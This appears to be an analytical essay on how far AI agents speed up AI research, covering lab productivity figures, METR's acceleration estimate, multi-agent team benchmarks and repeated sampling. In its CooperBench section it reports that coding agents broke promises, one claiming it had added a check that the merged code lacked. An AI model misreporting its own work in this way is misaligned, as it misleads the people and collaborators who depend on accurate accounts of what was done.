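OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about what agents were worth to them. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. On a team of ten, that means six people with agents would be as valuable as ten without them. If output is proportional to the number of people, agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

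That is a large benefit, equal to about two-thirds of an extra researcher for each person on the team, but it is much smaller than 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher might suggest. The AI use costs $2,400 a day at API prices, which could pay for two extra researchers at METR's rate for human work. The survey respondents were guessing about a hypothetical trade, and METR's trials have shown that people can misjudge how much AI helps them. The estimate would be lower still if some people on the team contribute less than others, because a manager would give up the least productive first.

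Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgment. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last. These interviews are closer to evidence of discovery than any count of tokens or experiments, but they show only that agents contributed to certain ideas, not how much sooner those ideas arrived.

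Agents have also reduced the need to wait for help. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to spend the time improving its systems. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took on those questions.

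This kind of help could speed up research considerably, since a researcher with a broken experiment may otherwise lose half a day waiting for a colleague. But it does not require many agents per person. One good agent that is always available may be enough, so part of what agents contribute at OpenAI comes from availability rather than parallel work.

### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three kinds of figures that would help the public follow AI development: how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee its actions, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data so they can monitor the figures.

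Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one example, Claude found the cause of a data pipeline fault, fixed the fault, tested the fix, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so a long project counts for more than a quick fix. Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind the 26% figure, which makes it less reliable.

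This 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things. OpenAI reports how often agents succeed when someone gives them a task of a certain length, while Anthropic estimates agents' share of all its research and development. If researchers delegated only a few easy tasks, agents could succeed at every one and still lead only a small share of the work.

The 26% figure does not translate directly into faster research either. If the tasks that Claude leads took people no time and everything else stayed the same, staff would work 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be smaller, because people still have to supervise those tasks, or larger, because Claude also helps with tasks that it doesn't lead. The figure also doesn't show how many agents were involved, since one fast agent could lead the same share as twenty slow ones.

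The Decoder reports that Anthropic called an eightfold increase in the amount of code its staff produce "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." In a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that the Mythos Preview model had quadrupled their output. Anthropic thinks the real number is somewhat lower, citing METR's research.

Anthropic and Redwood Research both put the gain in AI progress well below the gain in people's productivity, so even a fourfold gain in productivity would not make AI improve four times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress through productivity gains would take roughly ten times the benefit it had observed, whereas Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers about five times faster would be enough. The two estimates differ depending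 on how one models research speed.

Anthropic says that Claude's code was somewhat worse than its employees' code in late 2025 and roughly as good by the time of the report. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of API errors by a factor of 1,000. The drop in errors is much better evidence of useful work than a count of code changes, because it measures the effect of the changes.

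That same month, Anthropic published a test in which it gave nine agents an open-ended AI safety problem and let them propose hypotheses, run experiments and share what they learned through a common forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents closed 97% of a performance gap in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week.

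The 800 hours amount to 100 eight-hour workdays, or about 89 hours per agent. Two people working 40 hours each would put in ten workdays in total, worth $12,000 at METR's rate. On those assumptions, the agents worked ten times as many hours in total as the people, cost 1.5 times as much and closed about four times as much of the gap.

This is strong evidence that agents can outperform a small human team on some research problems at a similar cost. It is weaker evidence that working in parallel helps, because a single agent with the same 800 hours might have done as well but taken longer. The people might also have closed more of the gap with another week. The problem also had a measurable score, which lets agents find out quickly whether an idea works. Researchers have no such score when they are deciding which problem to study next.

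### Is AI itself improving faster?

METR investigated this question at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Globaia, it used internal data, staff interviews and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that speed, what was a year's improvement in the earlier period takes a little over six months.

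METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speedup in October. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, then without AI it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, which makes AI assistance a more plausible explanation. It also thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

Most of the benefit came from AI helping researchers. METR did not think that AI could yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life". This finding fits better with the 26% of work that Claude led and the decline in requests for technical help at OpenAI than with the idea that thousands of agents are already doing the research by themselves.

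The evaluation was not a controlled experiment, and outsiders can't check much of its evidence. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The result also covers only well-specified tasks, so progress may have been slower on work with less clear goals.

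OpenAI has published a different measure of progress, the log-perplexity of 13 models released since 2022. When a model reads a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower number means better predictions. OpenAI tested all the models on the same collection of its own code, which it had kept out of their training.

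*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

The timing makes it unlikely that large numbers of agents started this acceleration. At the beginning of 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used coding agents only modestly, and until June all the agents together ran for less time than people worked. The first models released after the acceleration began must also have been developed some time before their release. Agents may well have contributed more to later models, as the interviews about GPT-6.2 Astra suggest. The date the acceleration began is uncertain, though, because it depends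 on only a few models.

The sevenfold figure is based on prediction errors, so it does not mean that OpenAI's models are becoming useful seven times as fast. A model that learned from more code like OpenAI's would do better on this test even if it improved little at anything else. The figure is also consistent with METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic, which is based on benchmark scores, because the two measures use different scales.

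The number of discoveries would be the most direct measure of research progress, but someone has to check them first. On October 6, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, after a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. Many of the remaining results have formal versions that a computer can check. By contrast, testing a proposed improvement to an AI model usually requires a training run, which uses chips that could be used to test other ideas.

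## When does dividing one task among many agents help?

Dividing a task among several agents helps most when the parts need little shared information and a single agent would often fail. With equal budgets, teams of agents succeeded up to 81% more often than one agent at financial analysis, but 39% to 70% less often at a planning game in which each step depended on the last. Two coding agents that each did one job on the same program succeeded about half as often as one agent that did both. An inefficient team can still be worth running because it may finish sooner and can use more tokens than one agent could.

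### How a team splits a job and reassembles it

In a typical team, a lead agent divides a request among subagents, combines their results, and starts another round if something is missing. Claude's research feature works this way, according to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*.

A team of agents can lose time at every stage. The subagents can't start until the lead agent has a plan, and if the plan is vague, they waste time afterwards. Anthropic's early lead agents gave instructions as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Some early versions started 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each subagent a goal, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits. The prompts also suggest team sizes,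 from one agent for a simple fact to more than ten for complex research.

Subagents that write code usually work in separate copies of the program. Each copy falls further out of date as the others change, so an agent may spend an hour building on code that another agent has already replaced.

Then comes the wait. Anthropic's lead agent waited for every subagent in a group before it continued, so one slow search could hold up the whole system. Suppose ten subagents take ten minutes each on average, and their times vary at random as in the simplest queueing models. The slowest of the ten will take, on average,

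10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29 minutes.

One agent would need 100 minutes for the same ten jobs, so the team is about 3.4 times as fast, not ten times. A lead agent that handled each result as it arrived could give new work to the subagents that finished early. Anthropic expects to move toward this approach, but warns that it makes results harder to combine and errors harder to stop from spreading.

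The last step is to merge the work. For code, a tool such as Git automatically combines edits to different lines and reports a conflict when two agents have changed the same lines. Someone then has to choose between the versions or write a third. A merge without conflicts can still produce a broken program, for example if one agent measures time in seconds and another in milliseconds. Only tests on the combined program are likely to catch that.

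### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

Many comparisons between teams of agents and single agents give the team more computing power. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, tried to remove this advantage. They kept the prompts, tools and amount of computing power the same and varied only the model and the way the agents worked together. They tested 260 combinations across six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks.

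The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralized team has a lead agent that assigns work and checks the results. Members of a decentralized team discuss the problem until they reach a consensus. A hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets the others exchange some messages directly.

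The next table shows how two of these designs changed the success rate, based on the longer account in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). The changes are relative, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as +80.8%.

| Benchmark | Type of task | One agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Entry-level financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
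| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Technical jobs on a command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software problems | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations. A single agent goes through these sources one after another and covers each thinly. All four kinds of team did much better than the single agent on the financial analysis benchmark.

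All four teams did worse than a single agent on PlanCraft. The hybrid team lost least, at 39.1%. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. A centralized team had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third do the crafting. Two of the three agents added nothing, and their messages used up the budget.

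Decentralized teams did best on web browsing (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Averaged over all benchmarks and kinds of team, the effect of using a team was −0.3%, so using teams for every task in this mix would bring no gain. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* reports a similar result from a small simulation of a Mars rover. Separate agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning had no measurable advantage over one model given all the information, and they took longer and used more tokens.

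Much of the loss comes from conversation. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, a centralized team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. If each spends Kim and colleagues' average budget of 4,800 tokens, the single agent has about 670 tokens per turn, the centralized team 170 and the hybrid team 110. They estimated how the number of turns grows with the number of agents, n:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

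Doubling a large team therefore more than triples the number of turns. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents in teams of more than three or four have too little budget left for their own reasoning. But in a separate test with up to nine agents, teams using the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, so this limit isn't universal. A budget of 4,800 tokens is also tiny compared with that of a real coding session, and an agent with a hundred times as many tokens could communicate far more with its teammates.

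The budgets may also have been unequal. Single agents and hybrid teams had similar success rates overall, 46.6% and 45.2%, but the single agents had about five times as many successes per token, which would be impossible if both used the same number of tokens. The matching may have left out some of the teams' tokens, in which case extra computing power could explain part of the gain in financial analysis.

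*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) reported a widely repeated result that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold and centralized teams 4.4-fold. These numbers estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how much more often teams failed. Teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents, though a lead agent that checks results is still useful.

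### When one agent is good enough

Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule that would predict when a team is worth using. In their statistical model, the benefit of extra agents shrinks as the single agent gets better:

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × single-agent success,

with every quantity in standardized units. The effect reaches zero when a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Above that level, the single agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, while the costs of coordination remain. The rule gave the right answer for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

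A single agent's success rate doesn't always predict whether adding agents will help. Decentralized teams did better than a single agent at office tasks, even though one agent already succeeded 63% of the time. On Terminal-Bench, one agent succeeded only 34% of the time, but adding a lead agent and subagents made the results much worse. A low success rate leaves room to improve, but more agents can help only if the task can be divided.

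The statistical model fitted less well as the study grew. With 180 combinations on four benchmarks, it explained 51.3% of the variation in performance, and centralized teams gained 80.9% on financial analysis. With 260 combinations on six benchmarks, the finance result barely changed, but the model explained only 37.3% of the variation, or 41.3% with a different measure of the AI models' ability. It still predicted the best design for 87% of new combinations from benchmarks used to fit it. Predicting success rates on a new benchmark was much harder.

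The statistical evidence for the threshold is weak. The 260 results come from only six benchmarks, so for questions about kinds of task the sample is closer to six than to 260. After Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the 0.236 term was no longer statistically significant. The separate term for the single agent's success rate remained significant, and they take this as support for the threshold. But that term mainly shows that AI systems score higher on tasks where one agent scores higher, as one would expect. In the journal version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems right.

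The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models can handle many tasks alone that once called for a team. But people also give newer models harder tasks, on which a single agent may again fail more than half the time, so better models don't necessarily make teams obsolete. The study measured how often agents succeeded, not how long they took. A team that only matches a single agent's success rate could still be the better choice if it finishes sooner.

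### Two agents in the same code

Coding is the most common use of agents and one of the hardest to divide. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent in a pair had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible, but they usually affected the same code, and in 77.3% of tasks even the correct solutions written by human experts conflicted.

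The agents worked in separate copies of the code and could message each other at any time. Afterwards the researchers merged the two copies and ran the tests for both features. A small model resolved trivial conflicts, such as differences in formatting, so these didn't count as failures. For comparison, one agent working alone had to add both features.

Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent given the same total work. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. In a smaller experiment of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

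If each extra agent also added a feature, part of that decline may have come from needing more features to work at once. A 68.6% success rate for two features is consistent with each working 83% of the time independently. At that rate, three would all work 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual results were clearly worse, so the agents were also interfering with one another's work.

Some models spent as much as 20% of their steps on messages between agents. These messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for most models but did not significantly raise the success rate. The agents were fairly good at agreeing on who would edit which lines, but bad at agreeing on what the code should do. One pair divided the lines correctly and still failed because they never discussed the values their code would use.

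Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failures to find the causes:

- In 42% of cases, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist.
- In 32%, an agent broke a promise. One said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged program had no such check.
- In 26%, communication broke down. One agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer.

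The broken promises did more harm because the agents worked in separate copies and neither could see the other's code. Successful pairs made promises that were easier to rely on by naming exact files and lines, confirming who would do what, or offering each other a choice between two complete plans. Pairs that sent a plan in their first message had merge conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the rest.

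CooperBench is a deliberately hard case. A sensible manager would give two overlapping features to the same programmer, and the results suggest giving both to the same agent too. The benchmark also had no lead agent to settle disagreements. Khatua and colleagues expect human teams to gain from cooperation, but they did not test human pairs on these tasks, so the results don't show that people would have done better.

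### Teamwork or extra tokens?

Anthropic's research system is often the main example used to show that dividing a task helps. A Claude Opus 4 agent leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's internal research test. For one question, the agents had to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 stock index. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

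But the team also used far more tokens. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many. A team therefore uses 3.75 times as many as a single agent, as Epoch AI points out. If the score is proportional to the number of correct answers, the team used about twice as many tokens per correct answer (3.75 / 1.90). It may not have cost twice as much money, since Sonnet was the cheaper model.

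Anthropic also analyzed BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and found that the number of tokens used alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. On BrowseComp-Plus, a related benchmark, Kim and colleagues tested a centralized team structured much like Anthropic's. With a token budget meant to equal a single agent's, the team outperformed that agent by just 0.2%. The two results are not directly comparable because the models and questions differed. Still, most of Anthropic's 90.2% gain probably came from using more tokens, and only a small part from dividing the work.

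A team may still help, because a single agent may be unable to make good use of 3.75 times as many tokens. Its context window fills up, and old search results can distract it from new ones. A team spreads the text over several windows and passes on only the conclusions. Epoch AI adds that this saves memory, since an agent on its fifth subtask no longer has to keep the text of the first four in its context. A fairer test would give a single agent the same total number of tokens and let it start each subtask with a fresh context, keeping notes in between. If it matched the team, the benefit would come from dividing the context, which does not require agents to run at the same time.

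Running agents in parallel does save time. When Anthropic had the lead agent start three to five subagents at once, each using at least three tools in parallel, research time for complex questions fell by up to 90%. That is at most a tenfold speedup from roughly 9 to 15 simultaneous searches. The time saved is a more direct benefit of parallel work than the higher score.

A company also has to decide which agents should use its best model. Anthropic made the stronger model the lead agent. But on web browsing, Kim and colleagues found that centralized teams did better with a weak leader and strong subagents than with the reverse, in all three companies' model families. On tasks like these, finding the right information may be harder than deciding who should look for it.

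### Hundreds of agents on one program

Two big projects in early 2026 showed that large teams of coding agents can work, although CooperBench might suggest otherwise. In both projects, the teams worked only after the organizers changed how the agents divided the job.

Lin recounts in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, first tried a team of agents without a leader. The agents used one shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks, and a lock on the file prevented two agents from claiming the same task. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. Some agents held it for too long, did not release it or failed while holding it.

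Only one agent at a time can hold such a lock, which limits the whole team's output. If each agent needs the lock for a third of the time a task takes, three agents keep it in constant use and a fourth adds nothing. If the lock was the only limit at Cursor, where the team produced as much as two or three agents would, then each agent held it for a third to a half of its working time.

Lin then let agents read the file freely and rejected an edit only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but with nobody in charge, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the code kept changing without much progress.

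The version that worked had separate roles. Planners explored the program, created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker completed one task without consulting the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. With this structure, hundreds of workers could add code to the same program with few conflicts, and in about a week they wrote more than a million lines for a web browser. Lin had also tried an "integrator" to check quality and resolve conflicts, but it held up the work, and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

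Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes a system of many thousands of agents that ran for a week and made the vast majority of the changes to the browser. Cursor did not intend the browser for outside use and expected its code to have flaws. The project is good evidence that a very large team of agents can keep working on one program, but poor evidence of how much each extra agent contributed, because Cursor published no comparison with a smaller team on the same budget.

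Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used a simpler system and a smaller team. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can carry out. There was no lead agent, and each agent worked in its own copy of the code. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task. If two agents claimed the same one, Git made the second choose another. Each claim blocked only a single task, whereas Cursor's lock covered the one file every agent needed.

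The work was easy to divide at first because the compiler was failing many separate tests, and each agent could pick a different one. Once it passed 99% of them, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. Then the agents moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Compiling it was one enormous job, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, which made sixteen agents no more useful than one.

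Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, to divide the job among the agents. His test compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, an agent could compile more of those files with GCC until it located the problem. Since different agents were now testing different files, they found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding these took a further search.

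Whether a job can be divided therefore depends partly on how people set it up, and a better test can turn one large problem into hundreds of small ones. But here a person had to notice the problem and design the solution, which relied on a compiler that already worked. A team building something new would have no such reference.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux for three types of processor, but it relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on some machines. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimizations turned off. Toward the end, new features often broke existing ones, and Carlini could not fully fix the remaining faults.

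At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $20,000 would pay for about 17 days of an expert's time. Very few people could write a compiler in that time that builds Linux, so this looks like a cost advantage, even if the result can't yet replace a professional compiler. It is unclear how much of that advantage came from teamwork. One agent working for 32 weeks would have run for the same total time and might have got as far, with fewer conflicts.

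The two projects also differ greatly in tokens used per line of code. Carlini's agents read and wrote about 2.1 billion tokens, or about 21,000 per line of the finished compiler. Lin mentions trillions of tokens and more than a million lines, which suggests on the order of a million tokens per line. The comparison is very rough, because Lin's total may cover several experiments and a browser is a different kind of program. But the difference is large enough that a company planning to use hundreds of agents should measure the cost of finished work as well as the speed.

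### Nearly 2,000 agents on brain-cell data

Some scientific problems divide much more easily than a compiler. In October 2026, OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the Scripps Research institute announced a system that analyzed the effects of switching off genes in mouse brains. The data covered 1,947 disrupted genes and about 7.7 million cells, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports 1,946 agents, which suggests roughly one per gene.

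The agents analyzed how cells had responded, searched the scientific literature and connected the two. The system then combined their findings in a graph linking genes, cell responses, earlier research and possible biological mechanisms. This took 32 minutes. PerturbAI estimates that people doing the same analysis and reading in sequence would need several months to a year, though 凤凰网's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026) notes that nobody ran a human team alongside the agents to check.

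If all 1,946 agents ran for the full 32 minutes, they used about 1,040 agent-hours, or 130 eight-hour workdays. One person would need about six months to work that many days, which is well within PerturbAI's estimate. On these figures, nearly all the time saved came from running so many agents at once, since each agent was not much faster than a scientist. A hundred scientists could in principle divide the genes among themselves too, but few laboratories could assemble that many for a day and a half of work.

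In a blind comparison, biologists preferred the team's reports to those of a single agent 75% of the time. They judged novelty, supporting evidence, confidence and whether the lead deserved follow-up. As 凤凰网 points out, preferring a report doesn't mean its conclusions are correct. Extra tokens may also explain some of the difference, as with Anthropic's research system.

OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* raises the prospect of finding clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's diseases in minutes instead of months. The project shows that agents can produce leads that quickly, but PerturbAI had first spent months creating the data, and scientists still have to test the leads in a laboratory. If that testing is slow, more leads help mainly by giving scientists better ones to choose from.

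### Training agents to cooperate

In all these systems, people designed much of the teamwork by writing the roles, the instructions or the tests. Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that developers would train models to organize teams themselves, just as they had trained models to reason without being prompted to "think step by step." With enough trial and error during training, a model could learn how many subagents to start, how to divide a task and what to do when two agents disagree. Teams would then lose less to coordination and could take on work that is harder to divide.

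There is some evidence for this view. The good habits that Khatua and colleagues saw in successful pairs were rare, but the agents adopted them without being told to, so training could reward and strengthen them. Existing training may also cause some of the trouble. The researchers suggest that models learn to distrust claims they can't verify, which is sensible with strangers but unhelpful with a teammate whose files they can't see.

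Models may not become more cooperative just by becoming more capable. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where they were instructed to help others and lost nothing by doing so. The more capable models were not reliably more cooperative. If that pattern holds, developers will have to train for cooperation specifically, as Epoch AI expects them to.

The large coding projects give mixed support. Lin found that the wording of prompts mattered more than the model or the surrounding software, so hand-designed coordination was still essential in early 2026. But many of Cursor's improvements came from removing structure, such as the integrator, once the agents could manage without it.

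Moonshot's "agent swarm" for its Kimi models offers a more direct test of Epoch AI's argument, because it is trained to direct its own subagents. A higher score than a single Kimi agent would not be enough to confirm the argument, since a swarm can also use many more tokens. A more informative test would compare the trained swarm with the same model using hand-written roles, on equal budgets, and include both overlapping work like CooperBench's and sequential work like PlanCraft's.

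Training should help most with deciding when not to divide a task. The teams that lost 39% to 70% on PlanCraft had to split the work whether or not that made sense. A well-trained lead agent could do such a task alone, so it would rarely do much worse than a single agent. It would not do much better either, because even with training, one agent can't craft the wall until another has found the recipe.

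## Do many parallel attempts solve harder problems?

Many parallel attempts can solve problems that one agent would almost certainly fail to solve, as long as each attempt has some chance of success and someone or something can recognize the right answer. In an early test, a model solved 16% of software problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. It also used a new and much stronger model, and its figures don't show whether the model or the number of agents mattered more.

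### How the chance of success adds up

Repeated sampling means giving a model the same problem many times and keeping any attempt that works. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, which leaves an 87% chance of at least one success. About 34 attempts give an even chance, and 228 give a 99% chance.

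One agent that makes up to 100 attempts in a row has the same 87% chance of success as 100 attempts run at once. Because it can stop as soon as it succeeds, it makes only about 43 attempts on average. Starting all 100 at once costs more than twice as much but takes only as long as a single attempt.

Repeated attempts solve more problems, but far fewer than they would if every problem had the same chance of being solved on each attempt. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave a coding model a set of reported software problems. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If every problem had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, five attempts would have solved 58% of them, and 250 would have solved practically all.

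### Problems with almost no chance per attempt

The shortfall arises because some problems are much harder than others. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of a set, and a 0.01% chance for each problem in the other half. With 100 attempts per problem, it would solve almost all of the easier half and about 1% of the harder half, or about 50% of the set. With 10,000 attempts per problem, it would solve about 82%. If every problem instead had the average chance of about 10%, 100 attempts would be enough to solve nearly all of them.

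*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives what happens when difficulty varies continuously. After k attempts, the problems that remain unsolved are mostly those with a chance per attempt of about 1/k or less. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(α − 1), the share still unsolved after many attempts is approximately

constant × k^(−α).

The smaller α is, the more problems have almost no chance of being solved on a given attempt. At α = 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut the unsolved share in half, so reducing it from 20% to 5% would take 100 times as many. If p is zero for some problem because the model lacks an idea it needs, no number of attempts will solve it.

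A very small chance of success is hard to distinguish from none. A problem with a 1% chance per attempt fails ten attempts in a row 90% of the time, so it usually looks the same as an impossible one. After 1,000 attempts, it is nearly certain to have been solved, while the impossible problem remains unsolved. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that a test with n attempts per problem determines only n averages of the distribution of p, the chance of success per attempt (the average of p, of p², and so on up to p^n). The success rate with more than n attempts depends on further averages, so the data leave a range of possible answers even if the test includes unlimited problems.

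Researchers can still make forecasts by assuming that difficulty follows a particular mathematical distribution, as Kazdan and colleagues did in 2025. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* recommends reading such forecasts alongside the full range of values that the data allow. The same caution applies to using a test of ten agents to predict what a million would do.

Better models seem to gain more from extra attempts. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) studied HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and found that results fit

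log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k,

where Q is the success rate, C the computing power used in training and k the number of attempts. (A and the Greek letters are fitted constants, and this α is unrelated to the one above.) The last term makes the benefit of extra attempts depend on training, and the curve gets steeper as training compute grows. To see how much steepness can matter, take a model that succeeds half the time on one attempt. If ten attempts cut −log Q in half, its success rate rises to 71%. If they cut it to a quarter, the rate rises to 84%. When a strong model runs as a large swarm, then, the benefits of the model and of the numbers may be impossible to separate cleanly, because each increases the other.

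### Copies that fail together

Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to fail on the same problems. Agents that follow a common plan or read one another's work become even more alike.

Suppose an agent completes a proof if and only if it chooses the right approach, and each approach it might choose has a 2% chance of being right. If 100 agents choose independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%, as before. If they form ten groups and each group agrees on one approach, the chance is 18%. If all 100 agree on the same approach, it is 2%, the same as for one agent.

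Some problems avoid this difficulty because agents can look in different places. Anthropic considers the search for software vulnerabilities a good use of simple swarms today, since a company can point each agent at a different program or a different file within a program. The agents may still share blind spots, but they don't repeat the same search.

### Recognizing the right answer

Brown and colleagues used software tests to check which attempts had worked, so one success in 250 attempts was enough. Without an automatic check, a correct answer is useful only if someone can pick it out from the wrong ones, which becomes more difficult as problems get harder.

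The next table is for a checker that approves every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. It shows how many attempts it takes, on average, to produce one right answer, and how many wrong answers the checker approves along the way.

| Chance per attempt | Attempts per right answer | Wrong answers approved | Share of approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 9% |
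| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

A checker that is good enough for moderately hard problems is nearly useless for very hard ones, where large numbers of attempts are supposed to help most. *More Bang for the Buck* also considers checkers that make mistakes. Its method of dividing a fixed budget among many problems keeps its advantage over other methods as long as the checker is more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one. Checkers can easily meet this condition, but most of the answers they approve may still be wrong.

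The usual substitutes for a checker are a majority vote among the attempts and "best-of-N", in which another model scores all N answers and the highest-scoring one is chosen. According to *Best-of-Majority* (2025), neither reliably improves with more attempts. If a model gives a certain wrong answer 10% of the time and the right one 2% of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to beat the right one in a vote. With best-of-N, more attempts mean more chances for a wrong answer to get the highest score. *Best-of-Majority* proposes discarding the rare answers first and then choosing the highest-scoring of those that remain. This should remove many rare errors, but on a very hard problem the right answer may also be rare and be discarded with them.

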